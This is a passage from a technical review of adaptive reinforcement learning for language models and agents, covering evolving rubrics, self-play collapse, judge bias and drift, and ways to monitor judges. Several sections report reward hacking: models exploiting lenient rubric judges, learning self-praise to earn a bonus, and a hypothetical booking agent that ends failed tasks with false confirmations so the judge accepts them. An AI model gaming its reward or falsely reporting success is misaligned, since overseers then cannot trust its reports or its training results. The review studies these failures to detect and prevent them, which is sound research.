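Repeated judging does not help if the judge consistently rewards the wrong thing. A criterion that a report should exceed 2,000 words separates long reports from short ones every time, whether or not the question needs a long answer. Guan and colleagues filter out invalid criteria by using a frozen copy of the initial policy to reject new ones that are false, redundant or unrelated to the request. Three annotators examined the final criteria for 20 medical questions. Without the filter, 75 of 192 criteria (39%) were invalid, compared with 8 of 157 (5%) with the filter. The most common fault was a conflict with medical facts, but some criteria required a length or style that the question did not need.

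These errors made the trained model worse. Without the validity check, its score on LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark, fell from 53.75 to 47.81, below the untrained model's 49.25. Rewarding the policy for writing criteria that separated its answers also helped. When Guan and colleagues removed that reward, the model's HealthBench score fell from 45.13 to 38.92, while removing the validity check lowered it only to 43.13.

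The distinction matters even more when the rubric writer learns from the score differences it creates. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a separate system with a very similar name, trains the writer at every step and rewards it for a wide spread of scores. It also rewards the writer for covering varied qualities, agreeing with a reference rubric, and giving advice that improves the answers. One variant drops the reference rubric, so nothing outside the system ties the criteria to the intended standard.

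*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer only when scores stay high and nearly identical. Its system, RACE, first checks whether the answers are so similar that a new rubric would find little difference between them. If the answers differ but the scores barely do, RACE trains the writer to widen the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. This could amplify a mistake, because a small difference in scores is weak evidence of which answer is better. If the scores are exactly tied, a fixed rule chooses which answer the new rubric should favour.

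### Permanent criteria and outside tests

Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that changing the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Permanent criteria limit the drift. A permanent criterion has no effect on training while every answer satisfies it, but it affects training again once some answers fail it. Both DR Tulu and the system by Guan and colleagues have permanent criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) lets the wording change but preserves what the initial rubric was meant to require. RARE can replace its original criteria, so it relies more on tests outside the training loop.

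Developers also need a test that stays the same, because permanent criteria can't show whether the added ones are any good. RARE's 12 metrics stayed fixed, but GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also scored the scripts on those metrics, so it may have favoured scripts that suited its own preferences. *MetaRubric* instead uses a panel of three judges stronger than the one in training, and Guan and colleagues use a judge from a different model family from the training judges. Shao and colleagues found that the DR Tulu models with the highest training reward were not always the best on outside benchmarks, perhaps partly because the agent had learned the training judge's preferences.

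Fixed metrics can also be flawed. On RARE's fixed metrics, the trained 4B model scored 75.80 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.43. Claude's scripts did well on causal logic but poorly on endings and on covering the request, possibly because many hit the 8,192-token limit before the story was finished.

To check the results without relying on a model's scores, Tian and colleagues had five computer science students compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model had written them. The students preferred the RARE script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13, with no clear preference in the other nine. This supports the gain in the scores, although the scripts came from one training run per video type and the students were not professional screenwriters.

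Human comparisons can also reveal a trade-off that an average hides. When Guan and colleagues tested their system on 50 medical questions, annotators preferred its answers overall, mainly because they were more concise and relevant. But the annotators more often judged answers from the two rival evolving-rubric methods more complete.

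## Self-play without a task filter: an experiment on collapse

DR Tulu and RARE rewrite the scoring criteria but take their questions from outside the training loop. In self-play, the model also writes its own problems. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, and training updates both based on the results. Often one model plays both roles with different prompts. GenEnv works similarly but starts from existing examples. Self-play can start from almost nothing, so the developer needs no dataset, but the problems aren't guaranteed to make sense.

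In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed the task gate from self-play training. The gate is the filter that selects which generated problems the solver trains on. Without it, a model's accuracy at predicting the output of Python programs fell from 14% to below 1%, whichever reward they used.

### Absolute Zero: running the program to get the answer

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then predicts the output, finds an input that produces it, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.

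A problem enters training only if its program runs without errors, uses none of the software packages listed as risky, and gives the same output on two runs. The last check misses some unpredictable programs. For example, a program that returns either of two values at random passes half the time.

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.125 for a problem solved seven times, so the rule favours problems that the solver can barely solve.

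This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6, though it started from a different version of Qwen2.5-7B. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter version to about 13 for a 14-billion one. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a human-written dataset.

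### R-Zero: agreement in place of an answer

For many problems, no program can produce the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) instead has the solver answer each question several times and uses the most common answer as the label. The solver gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. The proposer's reward is highest when half the answers match, and it is reduced if the question's wording is similar to that of others in the same batch.

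Voting works as long as the most common answer is usually right. In a comparison in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.58 to 49.07, while Absolute Zero reached 46.42. But *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels falls from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Some decline is natural as the questions get harder, but by the third round the solver is training on labels that are wrong more than a third of the time.

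R-Zero also discards questions on which the answers agree too much or too little. This filter selects for difficulty but does not ensure validity, because a self-contradictory question can split the answers in half.

### Sixteen identical wrong answers

Pu and colleagues used a graded form of agreement. The solver gives 16 answers, and each earns the share of the group that gives the same answer. The table compares this with a reward from execution, which checks each answer against the program's real output:

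| The 16 answers | Reward for agreement | Reward from execution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 12 with the same wrong answer | 0.25 if correct, 0.75 if wrong | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| 16 with the same wrong answer | 1 each | 0 each |
| 16 correct | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first row, the agreement reward gives each correct answer a GRPO advantage of −1.73 and each wrong answer +0.58. The execution reward reverses the signs, giving +1.73 and −0.58. Training on agreement therefore makes the correct answer rarer until all 16 samples give the same wrong answer. Each then earns the full reward, and because the rewards are equal, the solver gets no signal to change.

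### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps, with one model in both roles. The solver had to predict what a Python program would print. They varied three things:

- *Solver reward*: agreement or execution.
- *Proposer reward*: 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts, using either the real output or the proposer's own claim about the output as the correct answer.
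- *Task gate*: with the gate on, a program had to run and give the same output twice. With it off, every response in a readable format entered training.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with two integer variables and 15 operators, such as addition and maximum. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Proposer reward uses | Solver reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
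|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Execution | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Execution | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Execution | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Pu and colleagues report only one result per combination, but the gap in Python is so wide that chance probably doesn't explain it. The runs without the gate also collapsed on two other tests, finding a program's input and writing code.

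In the table, solvers trained on agreement with the gate on reached 0.67, slightly below the 0.71 for those trained on execution. This contradicts part of the summary of the study in the review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which says that self-play collapses by default if either the gate or the reward fails. The contradiction applies only to the reward.

However, the gate has to run every program, which already produces the correct output, so a developer who can use it has little reason to reward agreement. When no program can produce the answers and developers have to rely on agreement, they can't use the gate either. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about the cause of collapse than as a remedy for systems such as R-Zero.

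### Two routes to collapse

Solvers trained on agreement collapsed because they settled on shared wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy. Without the gate, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver was earning nearly the full reward while getting almost every answer wrong.

Solvers trained on execution collapsed because the problems became ambiguous. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects. For example, a program might turn a set of three words into a list, which Python can order differently on each run. If all six orders are equally likely, a solver that fully understands the program still matches the recorded output only one time in six. The proposer receives a reward of about 0.83, more than it would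 for most fair problems.

The proposer's reward may have made this worse. Pu and colleagues give the proposer the maximum reward of 1 for a problem that the solver never answers correctly, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for such a problem. Absolute Zero without a task filter might therefore collapse more slowly.

Every valid expression in the small language has exactly one integer result, so the language rules out ambiguous programs, which is part of what the gate does. The solvers trained on execution did not collapse there without a gate, finishing at 0.50 and 0.58. With 150 test problems, the standard error is about 0.04, so neither result differs clearly from the starting accuracy of 0.53. The solvers trained on agreement still got worse, so their collapse does not depend on the quirks of Python.

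### When a better-grounded proposer speeds up collapse

In the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward was based on real outputs than when the proposer relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one might expect real outputs to slow a collapse. They suggest that the better-grounded proposer wrote cleaner problems, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer, right or wrong.

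The evidence for a general effect is weak because it comes from one pair of runs, both of which ended below 0.01. In the small language, the result was the opposite, and the final score was higher with the better-grounded proposer (0.38) than without it (0.18). The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems. The results do show that a more accurate proposer reward could not replace the gate.

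### Letting a few invalid tasks through

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested one that accepted every valid program and let each invalid program through with a fixed probability. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer relied on its own claims.

With a leak of 5%, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but validation accuracy barely changed (0.674 to 0.668). Validation accuracy was still 0.651 with a leak of 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. The collapse was not visible in a broader validation score that included easier and less related problems. At 40%, that score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

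Some of the early rise in the gap may be automatic, because a solver's attempts can agree on an answer to an invalid problem even though the problem has no single correct answer. The gap is still a useful warning because, before validation accuracy falls, it shows that invalid problems are reaching the solver.

A filter that admits 5% of invalid problems can also leave the training pool with a much larger share of them. If half the proposals are invalid, about 5% of the admitted problems will be invalid. If 90% are, the share rises to 31%. Training can increase the share further, because the solver's results on invalid problems affect what the proposer writes next. This may be why self-play tolerates errors less well than training on fixed tasks. Pu and colleagues cite Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who found that training on a fixed set kept most of its benefit with up to 15% of the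 verifier's labels wrong.

In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.668 reached when the same leak was present from the start. Large variation between runs could explain the discrepancy, and only repeated runs would show whether a late leak is more harmful.

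Even with the strict gate, the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the older problems in the pool. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Loosening the gate did not help, because the shortage of new problems came mainly from the proposer's failure to write problems of the right difficulty.

### Valid problems that teach little

A gate that checks for a single correct answer doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. They gave the proposer theorems that the solver had not yet proved and rewarded it for writing related ones that were difficult but provable. After a long run, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with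 fewer than 10% in the original dataset. The conclusions were also nearly ten times as long. The solver had more provable theorems to train on but made slower progress on the original ones.

The remedy was a Guide, a fixed copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved one. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. The Guide kept the new theorems close to the originals in form, but it raised the projected long-run share of solved theorems only from 65.5% to 67.1%, and the projections vary by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems mattered more. With neither those theorems nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

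R-Zero's proposer found a different shortcut, which was to write extremely long questions. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of word pairs in its questions. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered only because the questions had become so long.

Questions with different wording can exercise the same skill. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can be solved the same way as one about cars and their wheels. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while its questions became more alike in the reasoning they required. The penalty compared only the wording of questions in the same batch, so the proposer could also return to ideas from earlier rounds without penalty.

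The solver also lost variety, without becoming more reliable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Accuracy on unseen mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by the end. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

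### Human examples, memory and a stopping rule

Yu and colleagues reduced these problems by showing the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and including human-written questions in the solver's training. Their method, R-Few, drew on 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions. These are averages over nine benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
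| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, self-play based on documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, the full human dataset | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A small amount of outside material helped both models, though the full dataset was still better for the smaller one. This fits the argument of Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that the loop needs new information from outside to keep improving, because a proposer and solver built from the same model draw on the same knowledge.

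R-Diverse tries to improve the self-play loop without human examples. It translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, compares that program with those from earlier rounds, and lowers the proposer's reward if they are similar. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training. The 4B model's math average reached 50.68 after three rounds and 52.59 after five, compared with R-Zero's 49.07.

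Wang and colleagues' system, ATRI, can instead stop training before the decline. It trains a small language model on the questions and answers from one round and measures how much harder those from the next round are to predict. If this measure of novelty stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds, training stops. Across six self-training methods, average accuracy was 46.32 with this rule and 39.01 without it. But nonsense is also hard to predict, so the rule can't replace a check that the problems are valid.

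### What carries over to agents

A task gate is easy to apply when the task is to predict a program's output. The model gives one answer, the program has a ten-second time limit, and running it again can reveal most unpredictable outputs. But a second attempt at a travel booking may fail because someone else took the last seat, so a gate that required identical results would reject good tasks. A task can also give repeatable results when its request is unclear, as with SETA's hidden requirements.

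The size of the effect may not carry over either. CoEvolve's agents scored lower without validation, but their training did not collapse. The need to check tasks separately from rewarding answers does carry over. So does the need to measure true accuracy on the kind of task the agent is practising, because a rising reward or a stable score on a broad benchmark can hide a failure.

*Explorer-Zero* (2026) adapts self-play to long agent tasks by having the proposer act in the environment before it writes a request. The proposer's final state becomes the success check, so the solver's goal is known to be reachable. Saved intermediate states allow partial credit for failed attempts. The request still has to describe the goal fully. If the proposer booked a particular hotel in Vienna but asked only for "a hotel", the check could reject a valid booking.

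Other systems apply the gate to the proposer's reward. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) rewards the proposer only for agent tasks whose hidden checks pass a quality filter. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) requires each optimization problem to have an optimal solution that standard software can find. This keeps invalid tasks away from the solver and also discourages the proposer from writing them.

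Agents also need difficult tasks that teach them skills they can use on other tasks. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) notes that many generated software repairs are hard because they require obscure knowledge that helps little with other repairs. It rewards the proposer when training on a task would change the solver in the same direction as training on a set of validation tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) also bases the proposer's reward on the direction in which a task moves the solver.

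A language model can screen tasks that no program can check. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), a judge built from the same model as the proposer and solver scores each question from 0 to 1, and only questions that score at least 0.7 enter the pool. The judge trains alongside the proposer and solver, but its reward depends only on the format of its output, not on whether its judgments are correct.

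## When the judge is biased or changes

In an adaptive environment, mistakes by a judge such as the one in *Multi-Agent Evolve* reinforce the wrong attempts and distort the pass rate that many systems use to choose the next tasks.

### How judging errors reach the curriculum

A judge can accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one. If it accepts a share f of failures and rejects a share r of successes, an agent with a true pass rate p appears to have a pass rate of

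measured pass rate = f + (1 − f − r) × p

Suppose an agent books trips correctly half the time, and the judge never rejects a correct booking. The curriculum moves the agent to harder trips when measured success reaches 75%. During training, the judge starts to accept many more failures:

| Out of 100 attempts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 50 | 50 |
| Share of failures the judge accepts | 5% | 50% |
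| Failures the judge accepts | 2.5 | 25 |
| Measured success | 52.5% | 75% |

The agent has not improved, but it now meets the threshold. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, which requires 12 successes in 16 attempts, its chance of moving on would rise from 6% to 63%. If its true pass rate on the harder trips is 20%, the judge passes 60% of its attempts. The judge also passes 50% of attempts on trips that the agent never books correctly, so a system that selects tasks with pass rates near 50% would choose impossible ones.

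An over-strict judge has the opposite effect. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a 2026 paper on agents in the physical world, describes a judge that watched clips of a robot task and accepted 26.1% of failures. A revised instruction reduced this to 0% on the same clips, but the judge then accepted only 68.8% of successes. With the revised instruction, even a perfect agent would have a measured pass rate below the 75% threshold, so the tasks would tend to stay too easy, as they would with an over-strict verifier in RLVE.

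Constant errors affect GRPO less than they affect a curriculum. GRPO compares attempts in the same group, so a bias that raises every failed attempt's expected reward equally does not change which attempts look better on average. It only multiplies the expected difference in reward between good and bad attempts by 1 − f − r. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), artificial errors mostly slowed training on programming tasks while this factor was positive, and training stopped working when it reached zero. A curriculum compares the pass rate with a fixed number, so the bias directly affects its decisions.

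*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that reversing all the test results for a random 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one point on average, although the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three. The same errors could badly mislead Tencent's scheduler, because on an impossible task one group in five would appear to contain eight successes, enough to promote the agent.

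### Four faults

A judge's errors can follow four patterns, which affect a curriculum differently:

| Fault | What changes during training | Effect on the curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Nothing about the errors | The threshold corresponds to the wrong true pass rate |
| Bias that depends on length or difficulty | The tasks | Promotion comes too early on some levels and too late on others |
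| A new judge model or prompt | The judge | Measured success jumps or falls although the agent is the same |
| Work unlike what the developer checked | The agent's behaviour | Measured success can rise because the judge misses new kinds of failure |

A constant bias is the easiest to correct. If a judge accepts 20% of failures and every success, an agent with a true pass rate of 75% has a measured rate of 80%, so the developer can raise the threshold to 80%. This correction requires enough labelled examples to estimate how often the judge accepts failures and how often it rejects successes.

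That correction fails if the judge's errors depend on the task. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as judges of answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The judges recognized correct answers less often on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. In one study reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. With that judge, an agent that solved every problem in the hardest quarter would appear to fail about half of them.

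Length can push the errors the other way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treated longer and more complex sequences of tool calls as evidence of success, even when the agent had changed nothing in the environment. This example applies that bias to an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. The shares of failures the judge accepts are invented.

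| Steps in the task | True success | Failures the judge accepts | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 91% |
| 50 | 61% | 40% | 76% |
| 100 | 37% | 65% | 78% |

The agent passes a 75% threshold at every length, although it fails most of the 100-step tasks. The curriculum would keep lengthening the tasks without any sign that the agent could no longer complete them.

A judge can become less accurate without changing. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge drift" for both this and changes to the judge itself. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three fixed judges accepted more failed software repairs from stronger agents than from weaker ones, even on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. The results on difficulty, length and stronger agents all come from evaluating finished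 work, not from training, but a curriculum creates the same conditions when it lengthens the tasks and improves the agent.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

If measured success suddenly falls, a developer needs to know whether the agent got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. The examples and the human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

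Li's method monitors the judge's scores for new work and the gap on the fixed examples. It raises a score alarm if the scores fall and a gap alarm if the gap moves in either direction. If the gap alarm comes first, or within a set waiting period after the score alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the score alarm is raised, it attributes the change to the system that produced the work.

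Checking a stream repeatedly with an ordinary statistical test produces many false alarms. A common rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead treats each new gap as the outcome of a bet that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the winnings stay level on average, so they rarely grow large enough to trigger an alarm. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%, however often someone checks.

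Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings, one of assistant responses and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed after item 300. The main setup used 200 fixed examples and re-scored one of them after every five items. These are the shares of runs in which the method correctly blamed the judge:

| Change to the judge | Assistant responses | Summaries |
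|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced by the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Same model with a stricter prompt, waiting period of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

(The abstract gives 240 of 240 for the stricter prompt on summaries, but the results table contains 120 runs.)

The method never attributed the lenient judge's higher scores to the system, partly because its alarm responds only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is a better test because it can lower scores. In half of those runs the work also got worse, but the method was designed to report only the change in the judge, so a developer would have to correct the judge before looking for a second problem.

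The number of fixed examples matters. When the judge was made artificially stricter, the method used with 50 examples, re-scored a quarter as often, wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses. Even with 200 examples, the median delay in detecting the stricter prompt was 370 items on assistant responses, long enough for several bad curriculum decisions. Li studied monitoring of finished products, where new work arrives gradually. In training, a developer could re-score all 200 examples before each change in difficulty.

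Fixed examples don't test how the judge handles work unlike them. Suppose the booking agent learns to end failed attempts with a detailed but false confirmation, and the fixed examples contain nothing similar. The judge then accepts more of the agent's failures, but its scores on the fixed examples stay the same. Li's first alarm doesn't go off either, because measured success is rising. An alarm for rising scores would detect the change in the agent, but a developer could easily mistake it for improvement.

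Li identifies two other gaps. The human scores become outdated if the standard itself changes, and a set that mixes many topics is less sensitive to a judge that has changed on only one of them.

### Adapting to an evaluator without training

An agent can adjust to a judge's preferences even if its weights stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) tested this by letting DeepSeek-chat choose among 11 prompts, each suggesting a different approach to the task. An evaluator compared every answer with one written using a step-by-step prompt. The agent became more likely to choose a prompt again after a win and less likely after a loss.

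When GPT-4o was the evaluator, the agent concentrated its choices on a few prompts about twice as much as a random baseline did. Liu then measured whether habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The agent adapted to text tasks for 30 rounds and then to text descriptions of visual tasks for another 30. The coupling score is the distance between this agent's final prompt weights and those of a second agent that practised only the visual tasks, divided by the size of the second agent's weights. A score of 0 means the earlier practice made no difference.

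Eight runs in May 2026 had an average score of 1.176, but eight runs in June with the same stated model version all scored exactly 0. Liu attributes the change to a silent update of GPT-4o. However, five runs on 27 June through a different gateway, a service that passes requests to the model, again showed strong coupling, with an average score of 1.254, so the gateway could have caused the change. Exact zeros would also appear if the evaluator's replies had been unusable and the prompt weights had never changed.

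These results show that an evaluator can shape an agent's habits, but they are weak evidence that GPT-4o changed. The different prompts also had little effect on the content of the answers, so the agent may mainly have learned which format the evaluator favored. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for repeating these measurements, lists gateways and small samples among the known pitfalls. It requires researchers to record the evaluator's version, the access point and the date. These records would also help anyone comparing pass rates from different stages of training.

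### Exploiting a judge during training

Training gives a model many more opportunities to find a judge's weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. It ran the training in each domain once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different developers checked the judges' verdicts but did not influence the training.

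Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three outside judges rejected it:

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

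Part of the rise under the weaker judge may be automatic, because once the model stops making real improvements, judging errors will make up more of the new credits even if the judge is no more error-prone than before. The medical model's HealthBench score is clearer evidence of harm. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge continued to improve. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once with each combination.

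A stronger judge did not fully solve the problem because the rubrics left out important qualities. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, which encouraged long answers. Revising the rubric during training, as DR Tulu does, could add the missing criteria, but a lenient judge could still misapply them.

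Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to the reward to see when a model would find them. They trained Qwen3-4B with a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise of its own answer. They tested four features on each of two datasets. The model began to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps, and did not exploit it in the other two during the experiment.

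The model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. The self-praise bias took longer to emerge but did the most damage on the benchmarks closest to the training tasks. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A judge can therefore look safe for hundreds of steps before the model starts to exploit it. But the bonus was large and consistent, and natural biases may be harder to find.

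*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the problem without deliberately introducing a bias. The gap between the training reward and an independent measure of quality grew from 29% to as much as 44% on a difficult version of HealthBench. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template to satisfy the same criteria each time.

These three papers report training results for written responses, not long tasks with tools. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026 and found none that examined how errors in checking agents' work affect training. There is good reason to worry about how an exploited judge affects an agent's curriculum, but the effect still needs to be tested directly.

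### Choosing checks that fail differently

Where possible, a program should decide whether the agent has changed the environment correctly. In one experiment in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 points but raised failures involving the wrong object by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own success signal also raised task success, but wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

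Programs used as judges can still check too little. Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker found repairs known to be incorrect that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent can also reach a correct result through unacceptable steps. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when the measure also took the agent's procedure into account.

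Fixed human-labelled examples are good at detecting a new judge model or prompt. To catch the other faults, developers also need to label recent attempts from the current agent at each length and difficulty. The examples should cover the domains where the judge will be used. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a rubric can pass benchmark checks and still shift a judge's preferences in another domain.

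A separate evaluation judge can show when the training reward no longer reflects quality, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues. But different judges often make the same mistakes. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The evaluation judge also stops being independent if developers use it to choose a checkpoint or decide whether to promote the agent, because they then select for its errors too.

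Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, use changing rubrics to find an agent's weaknesses, but not to decide which fixes to keep. Their system edits the software around the model and keeps an edit only if the agent's score on separate validation tasks, under a fixed measure of success, rises by more than five points. With one of two models, the system averaged 53.7% on unseen tasks, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method. This comparison supports the system as a whole but doesn't show how much the separate check contributed.

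Human audits are the most direct way to find new kinds of false success, and they can be small. In the booking example, about 5% of accepted attempts are failures at first, and 33% are later. Suppose people examine 20 randomly chosen accepted attempts before each promotion and block it if at least three are failures. If they judge correctly, they would block the promotion 98% of the time at the later failure rate and 7% of the time at the earlier one. Detecting lower failure rates requires larger samples. To find out whether the judge is too strict, an audit must also sample rejected attempts.

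Developers can then use the human labels to correct the judge. Kleinkop and colleagues repeatedly revised a judge's prompt using recent human ratings of chatbot conversations. This could restore the judge's agreement with people after the mix of conversations changed, but no revision method or schedule worked best in every case. Because a revised judge may score the same attempt differently, developers also need to re-score earlier attempts with it before comparing the agent's new pass rate with its old one.

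## Does adaptive training make agents reliable on longer tasks?

Even with a perfect judge, an average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds every time or whether it can handle longer tasks than those it trained on. None of the agent experiments described so far tested both. The closest evidence comes from studies that measure existing models on tasks of different lengths and from training comparisons that mostly report average success.

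### How success falls as tasks get longer

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were sorted into four equal groups by how long a person would need. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, which gave 23,392 completed attempts. The study did not train any of the models, so its results describe the problem that adaptive training would have to solve but don't measure the effect of that training.

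Their reliability decay curve shows how success changes with task length. They define it using pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts, but the curves they publish show average success:

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
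| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Average of all ten | 76.3 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |

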